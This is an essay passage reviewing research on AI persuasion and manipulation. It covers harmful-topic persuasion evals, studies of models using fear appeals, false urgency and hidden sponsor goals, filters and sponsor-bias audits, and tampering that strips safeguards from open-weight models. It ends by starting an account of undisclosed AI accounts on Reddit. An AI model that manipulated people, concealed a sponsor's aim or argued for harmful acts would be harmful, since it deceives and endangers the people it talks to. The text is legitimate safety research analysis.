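The harm in the experiment was small, since the e-book was worth only a dollar, and most people who had chosen to keep their book still kept it after the researchers explained the experiment. But someone could use the same method to sell an expensive loan, and recruitment works in much the same way. A member of a controlling religious group can truthfully tell a lonely student that everyone eats together in the evenings and that she is welcome to join them.

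## Whether systems can tell harmful persuasion from acceptable persuasion

The recruiter who tells a lonely student about the shared meals says nothing false, so a truth constraint would let a chatbot do the same job. To stop the recruitment, the chatbot would have to recognise it as harmful and decline to help. Developers can try to separate harmful persuasion from acceptable persuasion by topic, so that the system refuses to argue for harmful conclusions, or by method, so that it may argue for most things but not with manipulative tactics.

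Even in theory, the line between acceptable and harmful methods of persuasion is blurred. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion, Jones and Bergen (2024) separate rational persuasion from manipulation much as El-Sayed and colleagues do, but they doubt that the line between them is always clear. They give the selective use of facts as an example of an unclear case. They suggest that experiments may be needed to determine how well the distinction holds up.

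### Refusing harmful topics

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from FAR.AI, introduced the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, the main test of whether models can separate harmful from acceptable persuasion by topic. It measures how often a model tries to persuade, whereas most tests of AI persuasion measure how far a listener's beliefs move. The eval focuses on attempts partly because it would be unethical to test whether a chatbot can recruit real people into a terrorist group, and simulated listeners are a poor guide to how real ones would react. An attempt that usually fails can also do serious harm if a misuser can easily repeat it on thousands of people.

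The test contains 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial social and political views, conspiracy theories, statements that would weaken human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture and human trafficking. The model under test is told to persuade a user of one statement. A second model plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is at most 20 out of 100. A third judges whether each reply is an attempt to persuade, and a fourth checks for refusals. Conversations normally last three rounds, but the main results come from the first reply.

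Three of the researchers labelled a sample of messages, and their majority label matched the automated judge's in 84% of cases overall and 77% on the plainly harmful topics. The judge did little better than guessing at rating the strength of an attempt on a 100-point scale. The test can therefore show that a model tried to persuade, but it can't measure how hard the model tried.

Safety tests more often ask a model for direct help with a crime than ask it to persuade someone to commit one, and the two kinds of test can give opposite results. Kowal and colleagues ran both on GPT-4o with the same 100 harmful acts. When a user asked for help committing the act, the model refused every time. When instructed to persuade someone else to commit it, the model tried in 59 cases. Further runs with other models as the judge or the simulated user gave rates between 56% and 74%. However, the request for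 help came from the user, while the instruction to persuade came from the operator. Models generally give an operator's instructions more weight, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that GPT-4o was safe on these subjects.

In March 2026, *APE*, from Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, repeated the first round of the experiment on three models from 2025. The table gives the attempt rates.

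| Model | Conspiracy theories | Controversial views | Weakening control over AI | Plainly harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 100% | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 79% | 96% | 93% | 3% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 13% | 61% | 20% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly declined to encourage crimes and argued for nearly everything else. Only o4-mini declined to argue for most conspiracy theories, but it also failed to argue for about four in ten of the controversial views, many of which people can legitimately hold and campaign for. Three models are too few to show that this trade-off is unavoidable, but the results suggest that developers who block conspiracy theories by topic may also need to check whether the model is refusing honest campaigners. The whole test cost about $16, so expense is a weak reason for developers to skip it.

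### How the line moved between models

In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (August 2025), Kowal and colleagues reported that even a fairly cautious model, Claude 4 Opus, attempted persuasion on about 30% of the plainly harmful topics. They had sent their findings to Google because some Gemini models' replies broke the company's policies. Google began work on the problem, and the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme conclusions than earlier versions.

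The team tested newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now had attempt rates near zero on the plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google's improvement had not carried over to its next model. The compliance rate rose and fell without a trend across a year of Gemini Pro releases.

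Gemini 3 Pro's rate also depended on how the operator set its reasoning level. It attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics with reasoning set to low, and about 25% with reasoning set to high. The extra reasoning may have helped it notice the harm, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not need it, since they stayed near zero at either setting. When the researchers deleted two sentences from the instruction, one of which called the exercise a research study, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time.

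Kowal and colleagues conclude that developers can make a powerful model refuse nearly all requests of this kind, but only if they deliberately train it to do so in post-training, the stage that shapes a finished model's behaviour, and test the result. The contrast between the three companies supports this conclusion. A customer cannot assume that a newer or more capable model will be stricter.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, however, refused to argue for conspiracy theories only 15–20% of the time. Kowal and colleagues count this as progress from roughly zero, but o4-mini had already refused far more often. GPT-5.2 mostly refused in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, but they openly allowed it to invent evidence, which may have made the request easier to recognise as improper. The two tests therefore can't show how much OpenAI changed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

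Evidence on later models is mixed. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' tests, the more capable models often refused manipulative tasks. But *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) tested ten models by asking them to write posts supporting 540 false claims. Claude Opus 5 explicitly refused three times and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 13 times. The other eight models, including GPT-5.5, never did. Training a model not to incite crime seems to do little to stop it from promoting falsehoods in general.

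Refusals can also depend on the language of the request. In *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, Begmuratov found that four open-weight models argued for conspiracy theories 85–100% of the time, and that small models' safety training worked less well in Uzbek. This was a five-week course project on a limited set of models, so the evidence is weak, but it gives developers a reason to test in more languages.

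Refusing some requests also doesn't make a model less persuasive when it agrees to help with others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven models on political issues in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models moved opinion more than standard campaign advertisements did, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. A company's model can therefore refuse to help with terrorist recruitment and still be the most persuasive of the seven on political issues. The topic rule is right to allow political persuasion, since people are entitled to argue either side of a tax reform. But the rule doesn't stop someone from misusing a permitted subject, as a fraudster does when selling a bad investment.

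### Banning manipulative tactics

A rule about methods would cover that fraudster, because it applies whatever the system is arguing for. The best evidence on what such a rule could achieve comes from nine Google DeepMind studies, published in March 2026 and described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people, with tasks in public policy, finance and health.

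Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100, for example on a proposed policy or on how to divide money between two funds. About a third of them then talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was told not to invent information or deceive. The rest read a set of cards, which also favoured one side. Afterwards everyone gave a final opinion and could act on it by signing a petition, investing a bonus or giving up part of the bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

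The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, maligning a group of people, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. A language model counted them only in the public policy conversations, because the researchers had checked its accuracy only on that subject. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model that was told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the model that had only a hidden goal, even though it had been told not to deceive.

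On public policy, both versions of the model changed opinions and won petition signatures more often than the cards did, and their results did not differ significantly from each other despite their different tactics. A filter that cut manipulative replies by more than two thirds might therefore leave a political chatbot about as persuasive as before.

There were exceptions in the other two subjects:

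- **Finance:** the model with orders to manipulate was better at strengthening opinions that participants already leaned towards. It was not significantly better at reversing opinions or at getting people to invest their bonus.
- **Health:** the model with orders to manipulate reversed more opinions than either the other model or the cards. The model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions.

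A ban on manipulative tactics might therefore protect people who ask about supplements more than people who ask about policy. The researchers suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about health also contributed to the differences, since participants found Gemini more repetitive and less engaging on that subject. The health cards, which quoted supposed reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive. Because nobody counted the tactics in the finance and health conversations, the studies can't show whether the tactics caused the differences.

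Two versions may differ in persuasiveness even when a test finds no significant difference between them. Kowal and colleagues make this point about Google's earlier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which found that the model was more inclined to manipulate than its predecessors but gave no evidence that it was more effective. The average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there was too little data to rule out chance.

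The individual tactics had mixed results as well. Beliefs changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that maligned a group or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model may have appealed to fear because the listener was already resisting. But if appeals to fear and guilt do make people harder to persuade, a filter that removes them could make a manipulative chatbot more effective. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

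The studies probably understate how much tactics can affect some people. They did not test manipulation that exploits a detailed profile of a vulnerable person, and a false deadline may sway someone afraid of losing their home more than it would sway a survey participant with a few pounds at stake.

### Hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. In a randomised trial, 233 people considered imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns with an AI agent running on GPT-4o, and rated them again.

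One agent tried to help, a second had a hidden aim of steering the person towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics. In the emotional decisions, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second agent and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the helpful agent. In the purchases, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent. The paper gives two figures for the helpful agent in the purchases, 28.3% and 35.8%, both well below 60%.

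Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to do harm. But their trial is weaker evidence about a ban on tactics than it looks, because nobody forbade the second agent to manipulate, and its instructions told it to consider the person's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy. The trial shows that GPT-4o didn't need to be taught how to manipulate, but it doesn't show that the agent would have done as well by honest methods. The Google DeepMind studies, whose instructions prohibited deception, are better evidence on that question.

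The trial found a possible drawback of banning tactics. When participants in the purchasing group commented on their agent, 28.9% of those who had talked to the agent with the list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the agent with only a hidden aim and none for the helpful agent. The groups were small, but clumsy pressure is one thing that puts people on their guard, so a filter that removes the pressure and leaves the hidden aim would also remove that warning.

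Li (2026) tested a filter of roughly this kind in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice*. The experiment used 25 fictional choices between two options, each better in one respect. A hidden sponsor wanted one option recommended and permitted lies and pressure. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the sponsor's instruction directly, it recommended the sponsor's option in 14.8% of replies and the rival in 30.4%. When a filter first removed the forbidden methods from the request, the model giving the advice recommended the sponsor's option in 26% of replies and the rival in 6.4%. In both versions, most replies recommended neither.

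Perhaps the model reacted against an openly manipulative instruction, and the filter removed the manipulation that had revealed the sponsor. Li considers this explanation plausible but can't confirm it, because the two versions also differed in other ways. The experiment involved one model and no human participants, so it can't show whether anyone would have followed the advice. It does show that a filter can remove every forbidden method and still pass on the sponsor's aim.

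### What the model isn't told

In the trials by Google DeepMind and Sabour's group, the model's instructions stated an aim that the participants didn't know. A developer could in principle train a model to refuse any goal that it must conceal from the person it is talking to. But a misuser who expected that refusal would leave the goal out of the instructions.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short, friendly note telling residents that long queues are likely at the library polling station. The note is accurate and its subject is harmless. The council could send it to everyone to help them plan their day. A political party could send the same note only to streets where most people vote for its opponents, to discourage them from voting. Neither a topic rule nor a ban on manipulative tactics would prevent the party's use.

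The harm in this example comes from three things missing from the request. The first is the sponsor, which the chatbot can't verify even if the user names one. The second is the choice of target. A message recommending a risky fund is ordinary marketing when it goes to a wealthy investor, but it could ruin a widow who has just received a life insurance payment. The third is the rest of the campaign. A single note about queues does little, but the party may also be sending false reports of closed car parks and broken lifts, each written in a separate conversation.

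This also helps explain why refusing requests by topic has worked so well on the worst subjects. People can tell that a message encouraging torture is harmful without knowing its sponsor or audience, because the harm is in the conclusion.

On other subjects the model could ask who is sending a message and to whom. But someone intent on misuse can lie, and honest users would have to explain themselves before getting help with a note about queues. Experiments offer little guidance here. Google DeepMind's researchers say they studied a model that itself manipulates people in conversation, and did not assess models as tools for writing material that someone else will send.

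### Disclosure and audits of the goal

Supporters of design constraints can answer that the model doesn't have to make the judgement alone, because an operator can tell the target who is behind a message and what they want. The target knows about her own debts and worries, which the model may not, and once she knows who the sponsor is, she can judge the advice for herself. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people the chatbot's instructions roughly halved its persuasive effect. Li also recommends that operators disclose their preferences.

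An auditor can test for a hidden aim without reading any messages for tactics. Li's method is to ask for the same advice twice, with the sponsor favouring a different option each time. The auditor then calculates

score = share of replies recommending the sponsor's option − share recommending the rival.

A system that isn't influenced by its sponsor scores about zero, even if it consistently favours one option, because that option is the sponsor's in one run and the rival's in the other. In Li's experiment, the score was 14.8 − 30.4 = −15.6 points when the model received the sponsor's instruction, and 26.0 − 6.4 = 19.6 points with the filter in place. The auditor doesn't need to decide which option is better, but does need access to the whole system, because testing only the customer-facing model, without the sponsor's instruction upstream, would miss the bias.

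A high score shows that the advice follows the sponsor, which is not always wrong. A chatbot that argues for whatever position its operator chooses will score high by design, whether the operator is an honest health authority or the director who opposes vaccination, so someone still has to judge the operator's aim. Disclosure makes this easier because outsiders can challenge an aim that the operator has stated in public.

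Audits also miss decisions made outside the system. The party with the note about queues used its own records to choose the streets, and its chatbot may treat every sponsor alike. An election regulator would therefore learn more from the party's mailing list than from any test of the chatbot.

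## Whether safeguards hold when the misuser can alter or replace the model

An audit, a filter or a truth constraint affects a misuser only while he keeps using the system that contains it. Depending on his access, he may be able to rewrite the instructions, alter the model or switch to another one.

### Three kinds of access

A hosted system runs on its provider's servers. Its users can only send it messages, while its operators can also write its instructions. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model has the whole model on their own machine. The table shows which constraints each of these three groups can change.

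| Constraint | User of a hosted system | Operator of a hosted system | Holder of an open-weight copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, such as the goal or a rule to be truthful | No, but can try to talk the model out of them | Yes, except for rules the provider fixes | Yes |
| Filters that check messages outside the model | No | Only the operator's own | Yes, by not running them |
| Refusals and honesty learned in post-training | No | Only through further training that the provider controls | Yes |
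| Knowledge left out of the original training | Can supply it in the conversation | Can supply it in the instructions | Can supply it or train it in |
| Logs, account bans and withdrawal of the model | No | No | None apply |

Users have the least control, but some get past the safeguards anyway. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts, although models were getting better at resisting. A provider can at least respond when someone finds a problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

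Some providers let operators train a hosted model further on their own data. The provider can screen that data, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have got harmful material past such checks.

None of these limits apply to an open-weight copy, because its holder can weaken or remove the trained refusals. OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update, but it could not recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. Many misusers wouldn't have to alter a model themselves, because thousands of models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point described a pilot test in which such models had almost no guardrails left. Persuasion may not require an altered model, since the four open-weight models in Begmuratov's small study argued for most conspiracy theories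 unmodified.

### How a small model matched a large one

The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that a misuser can give up a leading hosted model without ending up with a less persuasive one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed roughly 40% of the immediate effect.

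Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI had post-trained differently, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations had no significant effect, but using a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's output, did work. The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved, so it could predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

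Post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Using the reward model increased how far Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, moved people from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points on average for hosted models from the leading companies, perhaps because their candidate replies were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

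However, the small model relied on a reward model that was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's own service. The 56,283 conversations would also cost about $190,000 if each lasted ten minutes, at the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed in her 2021 essay. A government or a large company could easily afford this, but a lone fraudster probably could not.

A user can make a model more persuasive for free by writing a better instruction. The researchers compared eight instructions, and the most effective told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, were less effective than the basic one.

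Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one, even when the models had information about each person's age, politics and reasons. A limit on personal data would therefore have made these models only slightly less persuasive. It might still hinder a misuser who uses the data to decide whom to contact, but the experiments did not test this.

### More claims, less accuracy

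The instruction to use facts probably worked because it made the models include more checkable claims. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

The most persuasive settings were also less accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 81% of all claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professionals. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. This version was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version and about 13 percentage points less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model,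 instruction and training, people's views moved by 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

These figures don't show that lying makes a model more persuasive, though an operator who saw only them might think so and drop any truth constraint. When the researchers told one large model to fabricate information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims were also not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making a great many claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material, which would make the inaccuracy a side effect of the number of claims.

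A truth constraint could still make a chatbot less persuasive if it reduces the number of claims the chatbot makes. Suppose a chatbot makes 25 claims and 38% of them are inaccurate. A filter that deleted those without replacing them would remove 9.5 claims, and at 0.3 points each the chatbot would lose about 3 points. (This assumes that the claims cause the persuasion, which the study did not establish.) An operator with a strong case can replace the deleted claims with true ones, but one with a weak case will soon run out of them. This fits the experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which the constraint reduced the debunkers' effect by about 2 points and the bunkers' by about 7.

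Listeners' reactions give operators little reason to keep a persuasion system accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no connection between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that it had lied or made things up. A company that drops an accuracy constraint would probably not lose its audience's trust during the conversation, though it might later if customers or journalists checked the claims.

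Accuracy can also decline without anyone deciding to drop the rule. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models were told to stay truthful, but harmful or misleading content became more common in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was disinformation in one model's social media posts, which fell. The rates were mostly low. For example, misrepresentation in the other model's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The use of simulated audiences also limits the findings, although real people also preferred one trained model's product descriptions, by 56% to 44%. A company that tunes its sales agent on what sells should therefore measure accuracy separately, because an instruction to be truthful may not be enough.

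### What happens if misusers switch

A truth constraint reduced the bunking chatbot's effect from 11.9 to 4.55 points, a cut of about 62%, but those experiments gave the misuser no alternative. The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose every misuser starts with the same system and has the same influence. The provider adds the constraint, and a share *s* of the misusers switch to an unconstrained system whose persuasive effect is *q* times that of the original. The total effect that remains is

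0.38 × (1 − s) + q × s.

If half of the misusers switch to a system as persuasive as the original was before the constraint, 69% of the total effect remains, with 19% from those who stay (half of 38%) and 50% from those who switch. The constraint that cut each conversation's effect by 62% therefore cuts the total by only 31%.

The table varies the share who switch. One column assumes an equally persuasive substitute, as Llama-3.1-8B roughly was with the reward model. The other sets *q* at 0.7, because Llama-3.1-8B without the reward model had about 70% of the effect of the older GPT-4o.

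| Share of misusers who switch | Fall in total effect, equal substitute | Fall in total effect, weaker substitute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 62% |
| A quarter | 47% | 54% |
| Half | 31% | 46% |
| Three quarters | 16% | 38% |
| All | 0% | 30% |

A safeguard keeps some value even when everyone evades it, provided that the alternative is worse. The small model's improvement matters because each gain in what people can do with a freely available model moves the result from the right-hand column towards the middle one.

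Assuming that misusers have equal influence probably overstates the constraint's effect. Those with the most to gain have the strongest reason to switch models, and they are also likely to reach the most people. If the half who switch account for 80% of the influence, and their substitute is as effective as the unconstrained model, the total effect falls by only 12%. Propagandists who stay can also read each reply and discard those that argue for the wrong side, which reduces the constraint's cut from 62% to about 34%. If half of a group of equally influential propagandists switch and the rest filter replies this way, the total effect falls by 17%.

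Nobody has measured how many misusers of persuasion systems switch to an altered or different model. Evidence from another kind of AI misuse suggests that many will if they want something badly enough. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children, which hosted services try to block. Similarly, some drug users moved to other drugs when manufacturers made a painkiller harder to abuse. But a sales manager tempted to exaggerate may not behave like people determined to get illegal images or opioids.

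### Friction and audiences

Defenders of safeguards can say that most misusers are more like the sales manager. Switching models takes some effort, because he has to find another one, run it or pay someone to run it, and connect it to the company's website. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that anyone can trivially disable an external filter released with a model, but that such filters are still useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misusers. An operator who wanted a slightly more aggressive script might well give up when the model refused.

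This argument is weaker against professionals, and the usual reason for staying with a leading hosted model, its greater capability, hardly applies to persuasion. The International AI Safety Report estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. A year's lag might make a task such as hacking much harder for a misuser, but it would matter less for persuasion if even a tenfold increase in training compute adds only 1.6 points.

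A stronger argument from the defenders is that someone with a private copy of a model starts with no audience, while hundreds of millions of people talk to hosted chatbots every week. He has to reach people through email, a messaging service or a social network, and the companies that run those can demand proof of identity or close his accounts. He then has to keep people talking. Conversations in the 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues lasted a median of 14 minutes, but these were survey participants, and few people would give a stranger that long.

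The misuser may also need to reach the same people again. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline is a serious problem for someone who wants to change political opinions permanently, but not for a fraudster, who needs the victim to stay persuaded only until the payment goes through.

The same study tested limits on reply length and speed, which a messaging company could impose without controlling the model. The AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions, and still led by about 4 points after the debaters had coaching that let them practise against it. The researchers then limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about 90 seconds, which was how the debaters wrote. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage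 disappeared.

A limit on the length and speed of messages would therefore work on an altered open-weight model as well as on a hosted one. It would also slow honest persuaders and annoy ordinary customers, so a company might apply it only to unverified accounts that write to strangers. The slowed AI still persuaded people as well as the coached debaters did, and a misuser with enough accounts could run thousands of such conversations at once.

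### Safeguards inside open-weight models

Developers want to build safeguards into open-weight models that still work after someone alters the model. Hossain and colleagues tested how well such safeguards hold up in 21 open-weight models, five of which had defences against tampering. They ran nine kinds of attack, searched for the most damaging version of each, and measured how fully the altered model complied with harmful requests. They counted an attack only if the model kept most of its general ability, since a broken model is of little use to a misuser.

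All 21 models had at least one serious weakness. After the attack that worked best against it, each model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (full and convincing compliance). The special defences changed how well some models resisted particular attacks, but none protected a model against all of them. The tests covered harmful requests in general, not persuasion, but there is no obvious reason why a refusal to deceive would withstand attacks better than a refusal to help with a crime.

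Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can remove any trained safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal laborious enough. Whether they have done so has been hard to judge, because the developers of defences often report much better resistance than outside testers find.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training works better than adding safeguards afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained from scratch on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. These models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best added safeguards, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Part of the protection comes from the difficulty of finding good material to retrain on. For its attacks, the team used a research collection that was part of a project costing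 more than $200,000.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They removed medical words and phrases from the training text rather than removing whole documents. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although their largest model was still tiny by current standards.

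### Whether persuasion can be filtered out

These results give some support to Skladany's proposal to keep research on human weaknesses out of training data. A developer could probably keep a model from learning a narrow body of knowledge, such as the published experiments on anchoring. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works on precise facts from a small set of documents. But it has not worked reliably on general tendencies, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anything.

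Nobody seems to have tried filtering persuasion out of training data, and persuasion looks much more like those tendencies than like virology. The skill that mattered most in Hackenburg's experiments was using relevant facts to address a disagreement, and a model without that skill would be bad at explaining anything. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that someone supplies later. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the missing biology when it appeared in the conversation, and a misuser could just as easily paste in a sales manual.

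Filtering out only the harmful examples might not be enough either. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, trained a small open-weight model on arguments about uncontroversial subjects, after removing the 280 that deliberately used false claims. They tested it on claims from the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval without telling it to persuade anyone. After the training, it argued for 59% of the conspiracy theories, up from 23%, and for 4% of the plainly harmful acts, up from none.

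The study tested only one small model, and it measured whether the model attempted to persuade, not whether it succeeded. Still, training on truthful examples made the model more likely to argue for bad causes, which is a warning for anyone who trains a chatbot to argue for good ones. The result also suggests that a developer could not make a model argue only for good causes just by choosing wholesome training material.

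Anyone can already download a model with general persuasive skill, so records of what has changed real people's minds are the scarcer resource. Hackenburg and colleagues have kept their raw conversations private to protect the participants, which also prevents others from using them to train a similar reward model. Companies with popular chatbots could build a much larger record from their own customers' conversations and purchases, and no safeguard on an open-weight model would affect how they used it.

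## What developers' good intentions change and whether they last

A company's intentions largely determine what it does with its own customers' conversations. A well-meaning developer can give a system an honest goal, pay for safeguards that earn no revenue and turn away customers who want to deceive people. But these intentions don't bind a later owner, an operator who writes new instructions or a stranger who copies the method. They may not restrain the developer either, since people with a good cause sometimes decide that it justifies deception.

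### Fogg's laboratory

The psychologist B. J. Fogg founded the Persuasive Technology Lab at Stanford University in the late 1990s to study how computers could change people's behaviour for the better. Fogg (1998) argued in *Persuasive Computers* that machines have no intentions of their own, and that their intent comes from the people who design them, pass them on or use them. His examples were a designer who makes a video game to teach children healthy habits, a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser, and a dieter who buys herself a calorie counter.

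On this account, a technology can acquire a new purpose each time it changes hands, so Fogg did not commit what Ihde later called the designer fallacy. He still advised researchers to focus on products designed to persuade, because their makers had built the persuasive strategies into them. That advice doesn't fit general-purpose language models well, because the persuasive aim usually comes from the operator.

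In his paper's section on ethics, Fogg asked who gained and who lost from each product. A casino gains from a slot machine with lively animation, for example, while the gambler loses time and money. He wanted designers to avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom. He wanted researchers to watch for harmful products and take action against them or call on others to do so. But his main remedy was to teach people widely about persuasion so that they could use it on themselves and recognise when someone was using it on them, although the same lessons are just as useful to persuaders.

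In 2006 Fogg gave a more specific warning to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. According to the FTC's transcript, he described "persuasion profiles", which record the tactics that work on a particular person. He expected companies to trade them like credit reports. A car salesman could buy a customer's profile before she arrived, and a political website could adapt its approach to each visitor's weaknesses.

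Some critics have doubted how deep this concern went. Freed (2018) noticed that Fogg had removed from his website a boast that Instagram, co-founded by one of his students, had influenced more than 800 million people. The site now stressed his benevolent aims, and Freed took the changes as signs that Fogg was "feeling the heat". That may explain the new wording, but the ethical concern was already twenty years old. According to a lab statement reproduced in LittleSis' *Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab*, all the lab's students had to read the 1998 paper. Fogg also guest-edited the journal issue in which Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's eight principles appeared.

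### What his students did with the methods

A year after his warning to the FTC, Fogg helped teach a Stanford course in which students built Facebook apps and tried to get people to use them. *BJ Fogg on Persuasive Technology* (Carfi, 2008) reports that people installed the apps more than 16 million times in ten weeks. Once advertising money came in, some students earned far more than their professors, according to *The class that built apps, and fortunes* (Helft). It is less clear how much of this success came from Fogg's methods. Facebook's rules at the time let apps send a great many messages to users' friends, which could have produced much of the growth regardless of what the class taught.

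Fogg's connection to Instagram is also weaker than he boasted or his critics implied. Leslie (2017), in *The Scientists Who Make Apps Addictive*, describes a project by two students in Fogg's 2006 class, Mike Krieger and Tristan Harris, who imagined a phone that would prompt people standing in sunshine to send a picture to a friend somewhere gloomy. Krieger later co-founded Instagram, which clearly resembles the project, but a class project about sharing photos doesn't show that Fogg's teaching made Instagram hard to stop using. Harris, who worked on the same project, became one of the best-known critics of habit-forming technology.

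Another former student, Nir Eyal, wrote *Hooked*, a guide to building habit-forming products. One of its main ideas, which Eyal took from B. F. Skinner's experiments with rats, is to vary the rewards users get. Casinos already used the same principle in slot machines. Eyal also departed from Fogg by arguing that the most important triggers are feelings such as loneliness and boredom, not external prompts such as a phone's vibration. Fogg's lab probably gave the industry some useful methods and a few influential people, but companies that sold attention had strong reasons to find such methods anyway.

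Fogg told Leslie that he wondered whether some former students were trying to improve the world or "just make money". His intentions had affected what he studied and taught, and he gave some of his time to projects on health and peace. But he had no say over what a graduate did with the methods at a company that made money from its users' attention. Harris thought that Fogg and Eyal were both "nice guys" who overestimated how much they were empowering people. Eyal saw nothing wrong with hooking people on good habits.

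### Undisclosed persuaders on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich had much more control over their system than Fogg had over his students. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI-written accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They wanted to know how well language models could change minds outside a laboratory. Other members didn't know they were arguing with a machine or taking part in an experiment, and the forum banned undisclosed AI content.

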